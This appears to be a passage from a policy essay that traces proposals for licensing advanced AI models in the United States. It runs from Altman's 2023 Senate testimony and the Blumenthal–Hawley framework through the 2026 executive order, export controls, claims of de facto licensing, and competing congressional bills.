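Marcus, who sat beside Altman at the hearing, vouched for him there. A month later, in *Controlling AI*, an essay that Communications of the ACM republished, Marcus (2023) still judged Altman "at least in part sincere" and really worried about the risks. But he thought Altman's sincerity didn't matter, because Microsoft, as he understood it, had access to OpenAI's models and could race ahead whatever Altman wanted. Marcus feared that governments would make rules that "entrench the incumbents" while doing too little for humanity, and he thought this likely if large companies wrote the rules without involving scientists, ethicists and civil society groups. He still wanted governments to approve AI systems before large-scale release, and he treated capture as a danger to guard against in designing a license.

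Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that advocates of regulating AI research wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Ten days later, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to control how the industry is regulated. He feared that rules would destroy open-source AI and leave a few companies in control of what people read and see.

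Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar charge that month. He said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", according to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. He called this fear a bad idea that could lead to another bad idea, "burdensome licensing requirements" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

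If a company's interests discredit its arguments, they discredit LeCun's as well as Altman's. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted that Meta's strategy relied on open models such as LLaMA. A license that restricted open models would therefore have hurt Meta. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* answered the general charge by saying that some safety rules are only about safety, and that challengers to the largest companies were also asking for government action.

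Later disclosures damaged Altman's answer to Kennedy. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) withdrew his earlier trust. He pointed out that Altman had held an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, and had also owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, but had mentioned neither to the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer used it to challenge the truthfulness of the 2023 testimony. According to Tech Brew, Altman's lawyers accused Musk's lawyer of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in the cross-examination.

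Altman's statement that he had no equity was true of direct shares but left out something a senator asking about money would have wanted to know, so it is poor evidence that he was disinterested. The omission does not show that he proposed licensing to block competitors, since someone with a stake in OpenAI can also fear what the technology might do.

Marcus also cited OpenAI's lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for regulation. That lobbying, like Altman's turn against most regulation by 2025, is more consistent with a company that wanted to choose its own rules than with one that wanted heavy rules to crush smaller companies. It would therefore be better evidence of the danger of regulatory capture than of a plan to shut out start-ups.

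### Lawsuits and licensed auditors

Hawley was concerned that companies would capture a new agency, so he proposed relying on lawsuits instead. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He wanted a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to go to court, alone or in a class action. A company would find it much harder to win over every judge and jury in the country than a single agency. Hawley also thought the threat of lawsuits alone would change companies' behavior, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

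Marcus replied that the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. He wanted to keep lawsuits as one tool among several but saw gaps in the law. For example, courts can handle one false statement about one person but have no obvious way to handle billions of pieces of misinformation. Montgomery was more receptive and agreed with Blumenthal that a legal duty of care would fit Hawley's idea.

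Relying on lawsuits instead of licenses would spare a start-up the cost of applying, but a single large judgment could bankrupt it. Lawsuits are least useful against the catastrophe in Kennedy's question, because no award would make up for a pandemic. Gans prefers registration followed by liability, which has the same limit.

Anjana Susarla, who studies social media and AI, proposed in The Conversation that the government license auditors instead of AI companies, because she feared that the technology industry would compromise a new agency. Auditors would need credentials, training and standards of practice, and companies would set up review boards like those that protect patients in medical research. She wanted an effect like that of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened financial reporting by American companies, but gave no figures on how well that law had worked.

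Under this plan a start-up would not need the government's permission to release a model, and no single official could keep it out of the market. It might still have to pay for an audit, and a fixed audit fee, like the $10 million bill, is a heavier burden for a small company. The risk of capture would shift to the auditors, who would have a reason to be lenient if companies chose and paid them. Susarla herself warned of narrow audits that create only the appearance of compliance. The government could withdraw a lenient auditor's license, provided it had enough experts of its own to recognize a bad audit.

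## Licensing in later bills and federal policy

In September 2023, four months after the hearing, Senator Blumenthal's office published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a list of principles that he and Hawley wanted Congress to turn into a bill. Licensing was the first item. The framework also covered liability, exports to rival countries, transparency and consumer protection. It proposed a new agency, although Hawley had said in May that agencies usually get captured.

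### What Blumenthal and Hawley kept and changed

The scheme would have required licenses from developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models and from developers of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of the first group, although Altman had wanted to license only powerful future models and OpenAI was already selling GPT-4. The high-risk group is closer to Montgomery's thinking, because even a cheap, simple model could need a license if police used it to identify faces.

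The senators were vaguer than Altman about the requirements for a license. They wrote that companies should "register" with an independent oversight body, then listed conditions for licensing. A company would have to supply information about its models and run programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. These conditions concern the company's procedures, and the framework leaves open whether a company that met them would get a license if its model did badly in the tests. Altman had told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests. He had also asked for a power to revoke licenses, which the senators did not mention.

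Altman wanted auditors from outside both the company and the agency. Under the framework, the oversight body would audit license applicants itself. This would avoid relying on auditors who depend on the companies they check, but the government would need the scientific expertise that Blumenthal had feared it would lack.

As Hawley wanted, the framework would also let people sue if an AI system harmed them by breaching their privacy or violating their civil rights. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. Lawsuits would supplement licensing. To limit regulatory capture, the oversight body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

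### The September 2023 hearing

Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on the framework on 12 September. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal describes that hearing and the two before it as a means to legislation, which he hoped to achieve by the end of the year. The record therefore documents that the framework came out of the May hearing. It is less certain that Altman's answer to Kennedy influenced the framework, since Graham had also argued for a licensing agency and Microsoft had published its own licensing plan in May.

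Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but said it would not address every problem. He compared it to the license a person needs before driving a car. His plan combined Altman's agency with the existing regulators that Montgomery preferred. The FDA, for example, would go on approving drugs and would need its own experts to assess the AI used in them.

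Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned against half measures. He considered audits, assessments and certifications necessary, but said that companies reduce them to box-checking. He did not single out licensing, though his warning applies to a license that depends mainly on having the right programs in place. Hartzog wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all, and suggested banning emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public spaces. Those bans would have covered some uses of facial recognition, which the framework would have let companies offer under a license.

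William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need licenses. But he said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" and that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Altman had told Durbin nearly the opposite in May, citing American power over chipmakers. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the question, because a government that controlled AI through chips would restrict the company's sales.

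Dally also dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as science fiction. He argued that a model only produces outputs, so people can prevent serious harm by keeping a human between the output and anything dangerous. This rule is sound for a power grid, but it gives less protection when developers let AI agents operate computers with little supervision, as they now commonly do.

Kennedy also attended, but he did not call for licensing. He said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed, and he expected it to take baby steps. His own bill, with Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, would give consumers the right to know when content came from a "robot" and who owned it. Of the three answers he had heard in May, Montgomery's call for transparency is the closest to this bill.

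### Why the framework stalled

In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported licensing but wanted Congress to specify which systems needed it. It recommended thresholds based on "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms. If a new method needs half the computing power to get the same result, 50 units of computing would count as 100. A dangerous capability would then stay above the threshold even as it needed less computing power, though Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to lowering thresholds would still apply. The group also proposed a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection models.

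CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and emerging technology, argued that before the government could license AI companies, someone had to define what safety, responsibility and harm meant for the license. It offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point. The database would help with harms that have already happened, but it is a poor guide to an unprecedented catastrophe.

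CSET noted press reports that a bill would follow the framework. The framework never became law. Its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), still listed it as a proposal in a version based on a September 2024 copy. Hawley and Blumenthal's next major bill on advanced AI came in 2025 and did not require a license.

In April 2024, four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed that developers notify the government before training a frontier model and obtain a license before releasing it. The government would consider only extreme risks, from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It might allow anyone to download a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. This proposal was closer to Altman's plan than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had been, though the senators may not have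 based theirs on it. That December they introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, but it did not pass.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have set up a testing program in the Energy Department. A developer that released an advanced system without taking part would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would also have had to hand over what the department asked for, but they would not have needed to pass the tests or get the government's approval before release.

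### Altman's change of position

By then Altman had turned against prior approval. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz of Texas asked how much a heavy-handed, European-style approval process would hurt America in the AI race, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted light federal rules that would let companies move quickly.

Cruz's question was loaded. A person could oppose heavy-handed approval for AI in general and still support a license for a few extremely capable models. Altman had made that distinction in 2023, when he asked for a different framework for start-ups and open-source developers. He did not make it in his answer to Cruz, and he gave no new evidence that the dangers he had described to Kennedy had lessened.

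A year later, in June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI complied, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would seek a more sustainable approach.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration became involved after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos, its new frontier model, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a review of such models before release.

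The review has three steps. First, officials develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Finally, the developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model to repair their systems before attackers get a similar one.

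This is a capability threshold of the kind Altman preferred in 2023, but it covers only hacking and its level is secret. The order also makes participation voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Two days later, NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that this clause ruled out an "FDA for AI", an idea then circulating in Washington, but the rest of the section set up much of what a mandatory system would need.

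Ten days after signing the order, the administration turned to export controls. The Commerce Department placed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public. Export controls normally require sellers to get a government license before supplying sensitive products to foreign buyers. A model that anyone can use online has foreign users, so restricting exports can cut off Americans too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

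Blumenthal and Hawley had recommended export controls in their framework, but the aim of those controls was to keep advanced AI from China, Russia and other adversaries. The release of Mythos prompted the order, and the order's text does not refer to their framework or to Altman's testimony. The 2026 system resembles what Altman had proposed, but there is no evidence that it came from the 2023 hearing.

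### The case for calling it licensing

Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls releases as if it issued licenses, although no law gives it that role. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one, because the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

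Conner's main evidence is the sequence of events. The export controls came on 12 June. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July the administration gave it the "green light" for a broad launch. He argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, other companies could not treat a request as optional.

This is plausible, but OpenAI's motives are harder to establish than Conner suggests. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation. The evidence that Anthropic was compelled is much stronger, because it was responding to an order.

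Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI strategy, had reached a similar conclusion in June, shortly before joining OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he called the program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He therefore predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. Officials were more flexible than he predicted, letting Anthropic offer its models again at the end of June, and GPT-5.6 launched broadly in July.

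Ball's point about cost has held up better. A frontier model earns much of its money in the few months before competitors catch up, so even a short delay is expensive. A developer whose model has four profitable months would lose about a quarter of them by waiting one month, if rivals keep to their schedules.

The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026) that companies chose whether to take part in meetings and tests, and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to them. This is consistent with the text of the order but not with the export controls, which took control over releases away from Anthropic for more than two weeks. One of CNBC's unnamed sources said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners chosen for future limited releases. Quartz (2026)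 described the list for GPT-5.6 as "state-curated".

The table compares the two 2023 plans with the order and with what the administration did.

| | Who is covered | What the developer must do | Who decides | Can permission be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan, May 2023 | Models above a threshold of capability | Get a license, pass tests, undergo outside audits | A new agency | Yes |
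| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Makers of models like GPT-4 or for high-risk uses | Register, run safety programs, accept audits | An independent oversight body | Not mentioned |
| Executive Order 14409 as written | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Nothing, since review is voluntary | The developer | No permission needed |
| Federal practice, June and July 2026 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models | Limit access when the government orders or asks | The administration | In effect, yes |

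### Secret rules

The administration finalized its voluntary framework in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

Secrecy is reasonable for some of the tests, because a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well on them. It is harder to justify for the rules on who must apply and how officials decide. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Critics in 2023 had worried about a different advantage, which came from compliance costs. A start-up can raise money to cover those costs, but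 that doesn't help it prepare for a standard it isn't allowed to see.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that officials would probably use prior approval to punish companies they disliked. Conner, from the other side of politics, shares this fear. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label it a supply chain risk, and Conner imagined an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. Neither has shown that officials restricted Anthropic's models for political reasons, and Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, a company that suspected favoritism would struggle to prove it. Conner wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

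Ball's remedy is for private experts to audit the developers and for the government to license the auditors, much as Susarla had suggested in 2023. The auditors would examine the whole company instead of each model, partly because developers may soon update models every day and partly because they use powerful models internally before releasing them. At first the auditors would only check that a company was following its own safety plan. Ball, who was about to work for one of these companies, admits that this is a weakness but thinks they currently know best how to write such plans. The White House has since moved some way in this direction. Its AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

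### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

In October 2025, Biometric Update reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them and publish plans for reducing risks before release. He asked for much more in his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

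A power to stop training goes further than the 2026 reviews, which begin when a model is nearly ready for release. Officials would have to judge a model before it exists, as they would under the development licenses in Altman's written testimony of 2023.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". He had opposed limits on releases since the summer. In June, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported, he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot nearly matched the leading American models with Kimi K3, he wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race."

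The charge has some merit, since Anthropic could afford assessments and outside tests more easily than a start-up could. But Anthropic also lost the most from the export controls, which gives it an ordinary reason to prefer a law with known rules to decisions by officials. Ball observed the same change in the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement. Sacks's argument about China is stronger, because an American block on training would not apply to Moonshot.

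### The bills of late 2026

Congress has returned to the subject. On 23 July a bipartisan group in the House introduced a national framework for advanced AI, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

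A power to block a model is weaker than a license. If officials are overworked or can't agree, a model they could have blocked goes on sale, whereas a model that needs a license has to wait. The difference separates the main bills under discussion in December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
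- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.
- A revised FRONTIER Act, now led by Representative Lori Trahan, would also allow the government to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act stronger overall, because it covers models that companies use only internally and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

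The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would require permission at an earlier stage. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that laboratories would need credentials from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would decide what counts as advanced and could change the definition as the technology improved. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.
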